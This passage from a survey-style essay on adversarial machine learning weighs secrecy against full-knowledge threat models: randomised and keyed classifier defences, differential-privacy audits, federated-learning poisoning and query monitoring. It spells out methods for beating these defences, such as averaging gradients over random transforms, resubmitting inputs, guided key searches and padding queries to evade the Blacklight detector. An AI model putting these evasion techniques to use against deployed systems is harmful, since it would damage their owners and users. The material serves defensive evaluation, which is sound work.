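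A high success rate is easier to interpret, since one working attack proves that the defence can fail. But it does not predict what will happen to a system in use. S(full) was 100% for Grosse's detector, while an attacker who didn't know about the detector got past it at most 1.5% of the time. To predict its losses from these numbers, a company would need to know which attacker it faces and how long an uninformed attacker will stay uninformed. Carlini and colleagues write that someone protecting a particular spam filter from people with no direct access to the model will need a very different evaluation from someone who wants the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. Some researchers go further and argue that the full-knowledge standard is too strict for most real systems, but some defences also failed against attackers with limited knowledge.

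## Can randomness or a secret key protect a model?

Most of the defences in the previous section failed once an attacker accounted for how they worked. A designer who expects this can publish the method and keep only a small part secret, either a random choice that the system makes again for every input or a key that changes how it processes inputs. Random choices help a little against an attacker who has a single attempt, but can make things worse against one who can try again. Keys have done much better in their designers' tests, but they lack most of the properties that make a cipher's key secure.

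### A random choice as a strategy

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock does well only until the opponent discovers his method. A player who rolls a die to choose each move can announce this in advance and lose nothing, because the opponent still doesn't know the next roll. Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy, and they call rock-paper-scissors a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. The player with the die follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since he makes his method public and hides only the roll.

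*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) analyses transfer attacks as a zero-sum game. The owner of an image classifier uses either a defended model, trained or built to resist adversarial examples, or an undefended one. The attacker can't see or query the model, so he prepares an altered image on a surrogate, which can also be defended or undefended, and submits it once. He generally does better if his surrogate matches the owner's choice.

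The table shows results for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each number is the percentage of images that the owner's model gets wrong, so a higher number is better for the attacker.

| | Owner uses an undefended model | Owner uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

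Suppose the owner uses the undefended model with probability q. The attacker's expected payoff is

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) with an undefended surrogate, and

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) with a defended one.

The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the owner wants the larger one to be as small as possible. As q increases, the first payoff rises and the second falls, so the best q is where they are equal:

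30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q, so q = 6.40 / 29.72 = 0.2153.

The owner should therefore use the undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker then gets 36.07 with either surrogate. If the owner has to announce one fixed choice, the attacker gets 58.16 against the undefended model or 36.41 against the defended one. The owner would choose the defended model and lose 0.34 points compared with the mix, which is 17 more mistakes on the 5,000 test images.

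### What the cost of transparency measures

Fenaux and colleagues used nine attacks and 181 models, on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared a hidden choice with an announced one for the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. Announcing the choice made no difference in seven combinations and left the owner 0.02 to 1.04 points worse off in the other eleven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, announcing the choice left the owner 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. In the version published in May 2026, they conclude that "obscuring the defense status is a beneficial strategy for the defender."

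But in their game, an owner who announces a choice cannot randomise. The owner could instead announce that they use the undefended model with probability 21.53% and keep only the draw secret. An attacker who reads the announcement still gets 36.07 with either surrogate. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which implies that in a finite zero-sum game, a player who announces their best mix in advance does as well as one who keeps it secret. The entire 0.34 points therefore comes from hiding the draw, and hiding the method adds nothing against an attacker who plays well.

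Hiding the method can help against an attacker who plays badly. If the owner always uses the defended model and the attacker wrongly expects an undefended one, the attacker's payoff falls from 36.41 to 30.01. That 6.40-point reduction is far larger than the one from the mix, but it lasts only until the attacker tries the other surrogate.

The benefit of the hidden draw also depends on which mistakes count. The payoffs include mistakes that the models make without any attack, at rates of 24.22% for the undefended models and 28.34% for the defended ones. If we subtract these, the undefended surrogate adds 33.94 points of error to an undefended model and 1.67 to a defended one, while the defended surrogate adds 10.62 and 8.07. The defended model gains less error from either surrogate, so the owner should always use it and has no draw to hide. The same subtraction removes the benefit in seven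 of the eleven cases where Fenaux and colleagues found one. In those seven, mixing helps because the undefended model makes fewer ordinary mistakes. The original payoffs are reasonable if all mistakes matter equally, but using them means assuming that every image is an attack.

In the study's CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack that used an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points of error to the defended models, while the best one that used a defended surrogate added 17.19. Researchers who had tested transfer attacks only with undefended surrogates had therefore greatly underestimated how much error these attacks could cause.

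### Averaging over the randomness

The game requires the attacker to prepare an image for one kind of model, but a real attacker can look for an image that fools both kinds.

The same idea works against defences that change each image at random before classifying it, for example by rotating or blurring it. The attacker doesn't know which change the system will make, but if he knows the distribution, he can draw changes from it himself. At each step of the attack, he draws n random changes, calculates the gradient for each, and uses the average to update the image. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. It produces an image that fools the model after most of the possible changes, rather than after only one.

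With too few draws, the average is noisy. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the part all draws share. The cosine between the attacker's average and the best direction is then about 0.32 with one draw, 0.73 with 10 and 0.96 with 100. Averaging 100 draws therefore removes nearly all the protection, but takes 100 times as much computation as using one.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed how much a randomised defence's measured robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. They studied the Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence that applies many random changes in random order. Its designers had reported that its accuracy under attack was 24 times that of earlier defences. Because some of the changes have no usable gradient, the designers had attacked it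 using small neural networks that imitated each change. These networks imitate some changes badly, such as cropping, which can move a pixel much further than the networks can reproduce. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 52% under the designers' kind of attack and 25% under an attack that used the true gradient wherever there was one.

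They then built the strongest defence of this kind that they could, using only changes with a true gradient, and attacked that too.

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard package for testing defences, with averaging | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary averaging | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Their improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

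The improved attack still uses only a few random draws at each step, but it averages the model's scores before measuring the error, gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that agree between draws, and carries over information from earlier steps. In every attack in the table, the attacker knew how the defence worked. A tester who relied on the standard package would have reported 85% accuracy for a defence that gave almost no protection.

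Adversarial training did better on both datasets. Two deterministic models trained that way, neither of which depends on secrecy, kept 33% and 37% accuracy on Imagenette, and 45% and 47% on CIFAR-10.

### Trying again until it works

How often the owner draws also matters. If the owner in the ImageNet game draws once and uses the same model for a year, the draw becomes a fixed secret. An attacker with query access to the service can submit 50 images prepared on an undefended surrogate. If the study's averages hold, an undefended model should make about 29 mistakes and a defended one about 15, which is usually enough of a difference for the attacker to tell them apart.

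Drawing again for every image solves this problem but creates another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22) of working at least once in 22 independent attempts.

Repeated attempts have a large effect on the ImageNet game. An attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 91% chance of reaching the undefended model at least once. Images prepared on an undefended surrogate fool that model 58.16% of the time, so he will succeed with at least 53% of them. If the owner always used the defended model, resubmitting an image would not help, and he would succeed with at most 36.41%. Compared with always using the defended model, mixing the two lowers the success rate of an attacker with one attempt by 0.34 points but raises that of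 an attacker with ten by more than 16 points. Fenaux and colleagues considered only an attacker with one attempt.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label for each attempt, not scores or any knowledge of the model. The researchers compared randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, with a version that adds the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the random version fell below that of the fixed one, even with the 100 copies its designers had used.

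This calculation applies to an attacker who needs one particular image to get through. An attacker who would accept any of 22 different images gets 22 attempts against a fixed model too. Repeated attempts may also hurt him, for example if the service suspends accounts that keep sending the same image. The owner could calculate the random numbers from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same numbers, but the attacker could then get new ones by changing one pixel.

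Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness made the defences work. They attacked three randomised defences with full knowledge of each, then fixed the random numbers and attacked again. The results were the same for smoothing once the vote used about five copies, and almost the same for a defence that makes each image slightly more typical according to its model. But fixing the random numbers weakened DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating network. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern.

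They conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning step, which is fair, but 21 points is still a large loss. Part of the difference may come from the test, which used an attack from AutoAttack. That package had left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence at 85%, while a better attack left it at 6%. A stronger attack might reduce the figure for the random version too.

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that no small change to the image will alter the label. The proof requires random samples that the attacker can't tailor his image to, so it doesn't apply when the noise is fixed and known. In the experiment, attackers who knew the noise did no better, but designers who want a guarantee need the randomness.

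### Keys that scramble the image

A key could avoid the problem of repeated attempts because it stays the same from one input to the next. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) explicitly based their defence on Kerckhoffs's principle. Their system rearranges the pixels of every image in an order set by a secret key, and they train the classifier on the rearranged images. Everything else is public, including the architecture and the training data, and the attacker sees the label for any image he sends. He can't see the rearranged image or anything else inside the system. The designers acknowledge that he could easily work out the key if he had that access.

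Under standard attacks, an ordinary classifier misclassified 92% to 100% of images of handwritten digits, while the keyed one misclassified 9% to 18%. On pictures of clothing, the key reduced the error rate under attack from 61–100% to 12–28%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from about 8% to 11%. None of the attacks tried to discover the key. Even so, the simplest of them raised the keyed digit classifier's error rate from 1.4% to 18%.

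A digit image has 784 pixels, which can be rearranged in 784! ways, so the key has about 6,400 bits. The key's length is a poor guide to how much it protects. Suppose a key swaps the two features of the earlier model, which calculates 2x₁ − x₂. A model trained on the swapped features receives (x₂, x₁) and learns the weights (−1, 2), so the whole system still calculates 2x₁ − x₂ from the original input. An attacker who trains a surrogate on ordinary data will get the right gradient without knowing the key exists.

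The same is true of any network whose first layer connects every neuron to every pixel. If P is the rearrangement and W is the table of first-layer weights, then

W(Px) = (WP)x,

so training can absorb the key into the weights, and 6,400 secret bits protect nothing. Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Scrambling does change what these networks learn, but it also makes their task harder. On larger photographs, the cost is severe. When AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested this kind of scrambling, its accuracy without any attack was only 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

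### Smaller blocks and a search for the key

AprilPyone and Kiya's own defence divides the image into blocks, usually of 4 × 4 pixels, and changes each block in the same way. The blocks stay in place, so the network can still recognise larger shapes. A 4 × 4 block in three colours contains 48 numbers. Of the defence's three versions, Pixel Shuffling rearranges these numbers, Bit Flipping inverts half of them so that dark becomes light, and FFX Encryption replaces half of them with encrypted values.

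On CIFAR-10, the model with FFX Encryption was 92.3% accurate on ordinary images and 91.5% accurate under attack, compared with 46.4% under attack for a fast form of adversarial training. But the comparison is unfair to adversarial training, which has no secret and so was tested against an attacker who knew everything, while the attacker of the keyed model had to guess the key.

AprilPyone and Kiya had attacked with randomly guessed keys in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), an earlier paper about Pixel Shuffling. This time they also tried a guided search for the key by an attacker who has the model's weights. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the model becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. In a separate test, the attacker trained a surrogate model with his own key and relied on adversarial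 examples transferring from it to the protected model.

| Transformation | Number of possible keys | Attack success with the best random guess | With the guided search | By transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Shuffling | about 10^61 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Bit Flipping | about 3 × 10^13 | 3.8% | 77.8% | 1.5% |
| FFX Encryption | about 3 × 10^13 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

The search tries every pair of entries up to ten times, for about 11,000 trials in all. It defeated Bit Flipping, even though that method has 32 trillion possible keys. A partly correct key makes the model partly accurate, so the attacker can tell when he is getting closer. FFX Encryption has just as many keys but withstood the same search, which is more evidence that the number of keys is a poor measure of security. The designers tried only this search, so it is unclear whether a better one would find the other two kinds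 of key.

The low transfer figures are the best evidence for the defence, but a single transfer test is weak evidence. Fenaux and colleagues prepared nine attacks on undefended surrogates and found that undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassified from 9% to 98% of images, depending on the attack. AprilPyone and Kiya don't report trying an attack designed for transfer.

The threat model has a larger gap. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the model's output for an image processed with the correct key. But if the provider holds the key, every customer who sends an image receives such an output. An attacker can then treat the key and the network as one classifier and use its outputs to look for images it gets wrong, without trying to find the key. The attacker can also use the outputs to look for the key, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian's secret stamp. Taran and colleagues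 let their attacker see the output labels, but they didn't test an attack that used them.

Later designers have combined several keys. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) cites an ensemble of keyed models that Kiya's group proposed in 2021 as a defence against black-box attacks. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) proposes scrambling small patches of the image with several keys at once. A vote among differently keyed models is harder to beat, but an attacker can still query the ensemble as a whole. Before relying on such a defence, a company should want to see it survive an attack by people who didn't design it and who can see the real service's answers.

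### What the keys lack

These keys do badly on the 2019 guide's tests for a secret. Replacing a key requires retraining the model, which is practical for a small classifier but expensive for a large one. Neither group of designers shows that the system's answers are safe to reveal.

The keys are also weaker than a cipher's key in two ways. First, a partly correct key was enough to guide the search that defeated Bit Flipping. Second, an attacker may not need the key at all. A cipher can give unrelated outputs under two different keys, but two classifiers with different keys have to give the same labels to ordinary images. They may therefore share some mistakes, which an attacker can find using his own model.

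Cryptographers also try to prove that breaking a cipher would require solving a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Neither Taran and colleagues nor AprilPyone and Kiya give such a proof. They rely instead on the size of the key and on attacks they tried themselves.

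## What does it cost to assume an all-knowing attacker?

A system designed to withstand an all-knowing attacker also withstands weaker ones, but its owner may have to accept lower accuracy, add noise, or give up less demanding defences that would have been good enough. Researchers have measured these drawbacks for image classifiers, training on private data, and models that thousands of phones train together. In the last two cases, they come mostly from assumptions about what the attacker can do, and much less from assumptions about what he knows.

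### Accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training has resisted fully informed attackers better than most defences, but it makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Among the models Fenaux and colleagues tested, 66 defended CIFAR-10 models classify 87.72% of such images correctly on average, compared with 94.02% for 12 undefended ones, so the defended models make about twice as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the defended models trail by about four points (71.66% against 75.78%), which is the gap in ordinary mistakes from the transfer game.

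These averages don't isolate the effect of the defence. The undefended CIFAR-10 models come from a single code repository and the undefended ImageNet models from a standard software library, while the defended ones come from RobustBench, a public ranking of models from many research papers. The groups therefore also differ in architecture, age and training data.

A fairer test trains the same network both ways. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a fairly small image network.

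| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.07% | 82.60% |
| Square Attack, which sees only the model's scores | 42.67% | 81.32% |
| PGD, which follows the model's gradient | 2.25% | 51.59% |

Here, adversarial training costs about 10.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many images come from attackers. If a share a of them does, and the attackers have the model, the two versions are equally accurate when

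93.07(1 − a) + 2.25a = 82.60(1 − a) + 51.59a, so a = 10.47 / 59.81 = 0.175.

Adversarial training therefore reduces total harm only if attackers send more than 17.5% of the images, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Hiding the parameters so that attackers see only scores has a much smaller effect, raising the threshold from 17.5% to 21%. For this model's owner, what attackers know matters less than how often they attack and how much harm they do.

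Defending a model also sacrifices less accuracy than it used to. RobustBench lists a 2024 CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues that is about 94% accurate on ordinary images and 74% accurate under attack. Its accuracy on ordinary images matches that of the average undefended model in Fenaux's collection, although the best undefended models exceed 99%. Achieving this took a lot of computing, because the network is very large and was trained on a great many artificially generated images.

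### A guarantee against someone who knows every other record

Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one person's record, builds the omniscient attacker into its definition. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for failure, usually far less than one divided by the number of records.

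Suppose an attacker has every record in a hospital's training set except one, and wants to know whether the missing record is his neighbour's. He knows both candidate datasets, D and D′, so the model helps him only if training was more likely to produce it from one than from the other. Differential privacy limits that difference for every such pair of datasets, so it covers this attacker and everyone who knows less. If he initially puts the chance that the record is his neighbour's at 50%, and δ is negligible, seeing the model can raise his estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4, but over 99.99% for ε = 10, where the guarantee gives very little protection.

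The owner pays for a small ε by adding noise. In the standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, the training algorithm shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise before it updates the model. A simple sum shows how much noise this kind of protection takes. If each person contributes a number between −1 and 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

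With δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.8 for ε = 1 and 48 for ε = 0.1. An owner who asks for ten times as much protection as he needs therefore adds ten times as much noise.

Assuming an all-knowing attacker seemed to weaken privacy guarantees more than it does, because early proofs were crude. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) recounts that adding up the privacy losses of all the training steps gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate network. Researchers later used better mathematics to prove values below 10 for the same algorithm, without assuming a weaker attacker.

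### What weaker attackers can learn

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know how much of the remaining ε a real attacker could use. They turned the definition into a game. One program chooses two datasets that differ in one record, the owner trains a model on one of them at random, and a second program guesses which. If FP and FN are the rates of the two possible kinds of wrong guess, the privacy loss is at least the larger of

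ln((1 − δ − FP) / FN) and ln((1 − δ − FN) / FP).

They played the game with six attackers, each at least as powerful as the one before.

| Attacker | What he sees | What he controls |
|---|---|---|
| API access | The model's outputs | Nothing, since the extra record is a random one |
| Static poisoning | The finished model | The extra record |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every version of the model during training | The extra record |
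| Adaptive poisoning | Every version | The extra record, which he can change at every step |
| Gradient | Every version | The gradient itself |
| Dataset | Every version | The gradient and all the other training data |

With a guaranteed ε of 4, the API attacker on CIFAR-10 achieved a measured privacy loss of only 0.31, while the dataset attacker reached 3.6, close to the limit. The dataset attacker needed training data that the untrained network already labelled perfectly and a learning rate of zero, so the network never learned anything. The proof has to cover this case even though no hospital would train such a model.

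Seeing every intermediate version of the model helped surprisingly little. On a dataset of shopping records with a guaranteed ε of 2, an attacker with this access and a fixed poisoned record reached an ε of 0.25, and changing the record at every step raised this to 0.37. Direct control of the gradient helped more. The researchers suggest that future proofs could guarantee more privacy for the same noise by assuming an attacker who can change only a training example, not the gradient. They also found that an artificial dataset improved the attack, but they call the improvement significant in their results section and marginal in their conclusion.

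The 0.31 may also understate the API attacker's strength. He identified the extra record in 1.7% of the runs that included it and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the others. Taken at face value, these rates imply a loss of ln(0.017/0.002), or about 2.1. The reported figure is much lower because 1,000 runs produced too few correct guesses and false alarms to establish a loss above 0.31 with confidence. Even an attacker who never guessed wrong could not have scored above 5.60 in that many runs.

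Later audits found stronger attacks. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) tested an attacker who chooses the model's starting parameters but sees only the finished model's outputs. With a guaranteed ε of 10, the measured privacy loss was about 7 on samples of 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. It was about 6.5 on the full MNIST dataset and 5 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. An attacker can have this control in practice, because whoever publishes a model chooses the starting parameters for any company that builds on it. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) showed that hiding the intermediate versions of a model gives no extra privacy if the attacker can insert a gradient of his choice at every step. When he can't,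 a gap remains between the guaranteed and measured losses, which may come from loose proofs, weak attacks or both.

An owner who had relied on the 2021 measurements would have underestimated the risk. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on such measurements. They mention earlier work suggesting that training language models with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice because known attacks extracted so little. Such a model has almost no guarantee if somebody finds a better attack.

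They also point out that some systems give participants the powers the proof assumes. In federated learning, outsiders can see the intermediate models and submit their own gradients.

### Attackers in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or banks, train one model together without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of these clients trains it on its own data and sends back an update, which is the change it made to the parameters. The server then averages the updates. Google trains next-word prediction this way for Gboard, its phone keyboard.

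An attacker who controls a client can send any update. Researchers have designed aggregation rules that discard or shrink suspicious updates, and attacks that get around those rules. One such attack, Little Is Enough, keeps its updates close to the honest average. Suppose, for illustration, that honest clients change one parameter by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. An attacker who knows this can have all his clients send 0.10 − 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, which looks like an ordinary client's update. If he controls 20% of the clients, he lowers the average from 0.10 to 0.088, and he can do the same for every parameter in every round.

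Some attacks of this kind assume that the attacker sees the honest clients' updates before he sends his own. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical, because he would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline himself. But he can estimate the average honest update by training normally on the data of the clients he controls.

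The number of clients the attacker controls matters more. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that earlier researchers studying attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would be 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at the paper's price of about $25 each. The researchers think an attacker could realistically poison the data on up to 0.1% of clients. Writing the updates himself requires breaking into the devices, so they set that limit at 0.01%, which is still 100,000 phones.

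They then tested these shares against a server that simply averages the updates, with no defence at all.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call the undefended system highly robust, which is too favorable a description of a system that can lose nine or ten points. There is also reason to be cautious about the figures. The paper first gives the FEMNIST losses as 2 points for poisoned data and 10 for poisoned updates, but later gives them as about 5 and 2. The CIFAR-10 simulation had only 1,000 clients, so 0.01% of them would be a tenth of a client.

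The losses are small mainly because the server rarely selects a compromised client. The FEMNIST simulation had 34,000 clients, so 0.01% of them is about three. The server picked 50 clients per round, so one of the three would take part in about one round in 230, or about twice in the 500 rounds of training. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for a common experimental set-up in which the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round. An attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round.

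### What the stronger rules cost

Some aggregation rules designed for powerful attackers greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging gives 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, a rule that keeps a single client's update and discards the rest, gives 46.9%. Two rules with a proven guarantee for each prediction give 74.2% and 64.1%. Other rules lose little or no accuracy but need more computation. Multi-krum, which averages several selected updates, reaches 86.2%, but its running time grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. With 5,000 clients, which Shejwalkar and colleagues give as a realistic maximum, there are about 12.5 million pairs of updates to compare.

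They found that a much simpler rule, norm-bounding, was enough. If an update is longer than a threshold τ, the server scales it down to length τ before averaging. This did not reduce accuracy in their CIFAR-10 test, and it takes little more computation than averaging alone. At the realistic shares, attacks reduced accuracy by at most one point on all three datasets. A longer attack, using 0.1% of the clients over 5,000 rounds, lowered accuracy under norm-bounding by just under 5 points but did not affect Multi-krum.

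The tests followed Kerckhoffs's principle, so the attacker knew the aggregation rule and the exact value of τ. Assuming this knowledge put no extra burden on the defender. The burdensome assumption in earlier work was that the attacker controlled a quarter or half of the clients, which concerns his capability rather than his knowledge.

Industry seems to have reached a similar conclusion about the elaborate rules. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, and only three offer any of these rules.

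### Fake phones and single targets

Later studies agree that earlier tests exaggerated the danger, but they disagree about what is realistic. Chen and colleagues found that attacks became less stable under practical conditions, and that some lost their effect or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The attacker they consider practical still controls 1% to 10% of clients, at least a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar's group allows for poisoned updates. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports negligible damage to detectors of spam text messages and Android malware when up to 5% of clients have poisoned data. Even when 40% of clients had a quarter of their data poisoned, accuracy fell by 0.81% for spam and 1.21% for malware.

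Other researchers doubt that controlling a large share of clients is so expensive. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) says that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop with Android emulators. He sees only the models that the server sends to his fake phones, and doesn't know any honest client's data or updates, or which defence the server uses. Shejwalkar's group had assumed that the provider keeps fake accounts out, and wrote that a provider who can't should fix that before using federated learning. So whether a lightweight defence like norm-bounding is enough depends on how well another part of the system detects fake phones.

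An attacker also has options between buying phones and faking them. Mozaffari and Choudhary (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe an attacker who breaks into a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the synthetic data to prepare a stronger attack. In *XFED* (2026), malware on each compromised device prepares its own poisoned update without contacting the others, so there is no communication between them to detect. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed for the realistic ranges that Shejwalkar's group proposed.

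The reassuring results also apply only to attackers who want to reduce overall accuracy. Shejwalkar's group cite earlier work in which the server used plain averaging and a single compromised client made the model misclassify one chosen example every time, an error that would barely change average accuracy. The company that wanted to block a competitor's bid had the same kind of aim.

### Do defences face stricter rules than attacks?

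Eykholt and colleagues argue that assuming an omniscient attacker has also held back research. They write that reviewers accept attacks that assume generous access to a model but expect a defence to be almost perfect, withstand attacks nobody has invented yet, and be part of the model itself. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. They describe two papers that a machine learning conference rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one suspected that the defence merely hid the gradient, and a reviewer of the other asked for adaptive attacks that the designers had already tried.

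Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on a system that detects suspicious access to patients' records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has the detection model. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows roughly 24,700 access requests from a single week. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who worked every day that week would see about 140 patients. Anyone who could obtain the other requests, along with the model, would probably work in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the detector altogether.

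Eykholt's group make a good case that this attack is unrealistic. The publication counts are weaker evidence, because they don't show how many defences reviewers rejected or how many of those worked. Many published defences had failed badly by then, which gave reviewers a good reason to be suspicious. The group say they make no judgement about whether the two rejected defences were effective.

They also tested the kind of defence they think researchers neglect. An attacker looking for an adversarial example usually sends a series of nearly identical images, so the owner can watch for these instead of making the model more robust. They used Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to one of the last 50. In 100 trials on the adversarially trained network, PGD and Square Attack both succeeded every time without Blacklight. With it, PGD succeeded before the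 alarm 7 times and Square Attack 13 times.

The researchers then let the attacker send unrelated images between his attempts. With 35 images each time, successes rose to 25 for PGD and 23 for Square Attack. With longer gaps he succeeded almost every time, because the detector no longer stored his previous attempt. Blacklight's protection therefore depends largely on keeping the length of its memory secret, and the attacker loses little by guessing too high. PGD needed about seven rounds on average, so sending 50 extra images between rounds would take about 300 queries in total. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this still slows the attacker down, and that he is detected if he guesses too low. The owner can also lengthen the memory. Eykholt's team found no false alarms among more than 130,000 images and voice commands from three test sets, though such sets are unlikely to include a customer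 who sends the same photo twice.

Monitoring does nothing against an attacker who doesn't need to send suspicious queries. He can train a surrogate on the answers to ordinary queries, as the researchers acknowledge, or he may get the model itself. In one of their own cases, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to the police, exposed its source code and security credentials through a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about its models and prepare attacks offline. Eykholt's group reasonably treat this as a failure of ordinary security that the company should have prevented, but a company that had given up robust training because its model was secret would have lost the protection of both.

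A company can also use both. PGD succeeded 7 times against adversarial training and Blacklight together, compared with 41 times against Blacklight on the ordinary network. Monitoring is worth having even if it would fail as the only defence. The dissenters Saltzer and Schroeder described held a similar view of secret designs.

### A precedent from cryptography

Cryptographers have had this argument too. Around 1990, they began to define security against a chosen-ciphertext attacker, who can have any encrypted message decrypted except the one he wants to read. Such an attacker seemed unrealistic, since nobody would decrypt messages for him, and engineers kept using encryption that did not meet the definition.

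In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were already offering a small part of it. When a browser opened a secure connection, it encrypted a secret number m with the server's public key (e, n) and sent c = m^e mod n. An attacker who had recorded c could then proceed as follows:

1. He picks a number s and sends the server c · s^e mod n. The server decrypts this to m · s mod n.
2. The server checks whether the result begins with the two bytes that mark a properly formatted message. Many servers returned an error message if it did not.
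3. If the server reports no such error, the attacker knows that m · s mod n lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of m.
4. He repeats this with other values of s until only one value of m is left, and can then read the recorded connection.

The attack took about a million messages. Each answer was only a yes or no, like a hard label, and the attacker never saw a decrypted message. Many operators kept the old encryption and changed their servers to hide the error. Their security then depended on a secret that queries could reveal. In 2017, Böck, Somorovsky and Young found that variants of the attack still worked against well-known sites, including Facebook and PayPal.

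The precedent supports designing for attackers who seem too strong, but it is a single case, remembered because the unlikely attacker turned up. The defense also required only a small sacrifice. A newer message format designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks leaves room for about 30 fewer bytes per message, a loss small enough that nobody needs to estimate how likely the attacker is. The same reasoning supports telling a federated attacker the value of τ, which sacrifices nothing. It helps the owner of an image classifier much less, because they might have to give up ten points of accuracy and so need to know how often anyone will attack.

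## What do real attackers know and do?

Criminals often attack learned systems with methods that need little knowledge of the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for cases of the attacks that researchers mostly study, which follow the model's gradient, and found no clear example. Their evidence is useful for judging what ordinary attackers do, but much weaker for judging what a skilled attacker could do.

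### A hundred phishing pages

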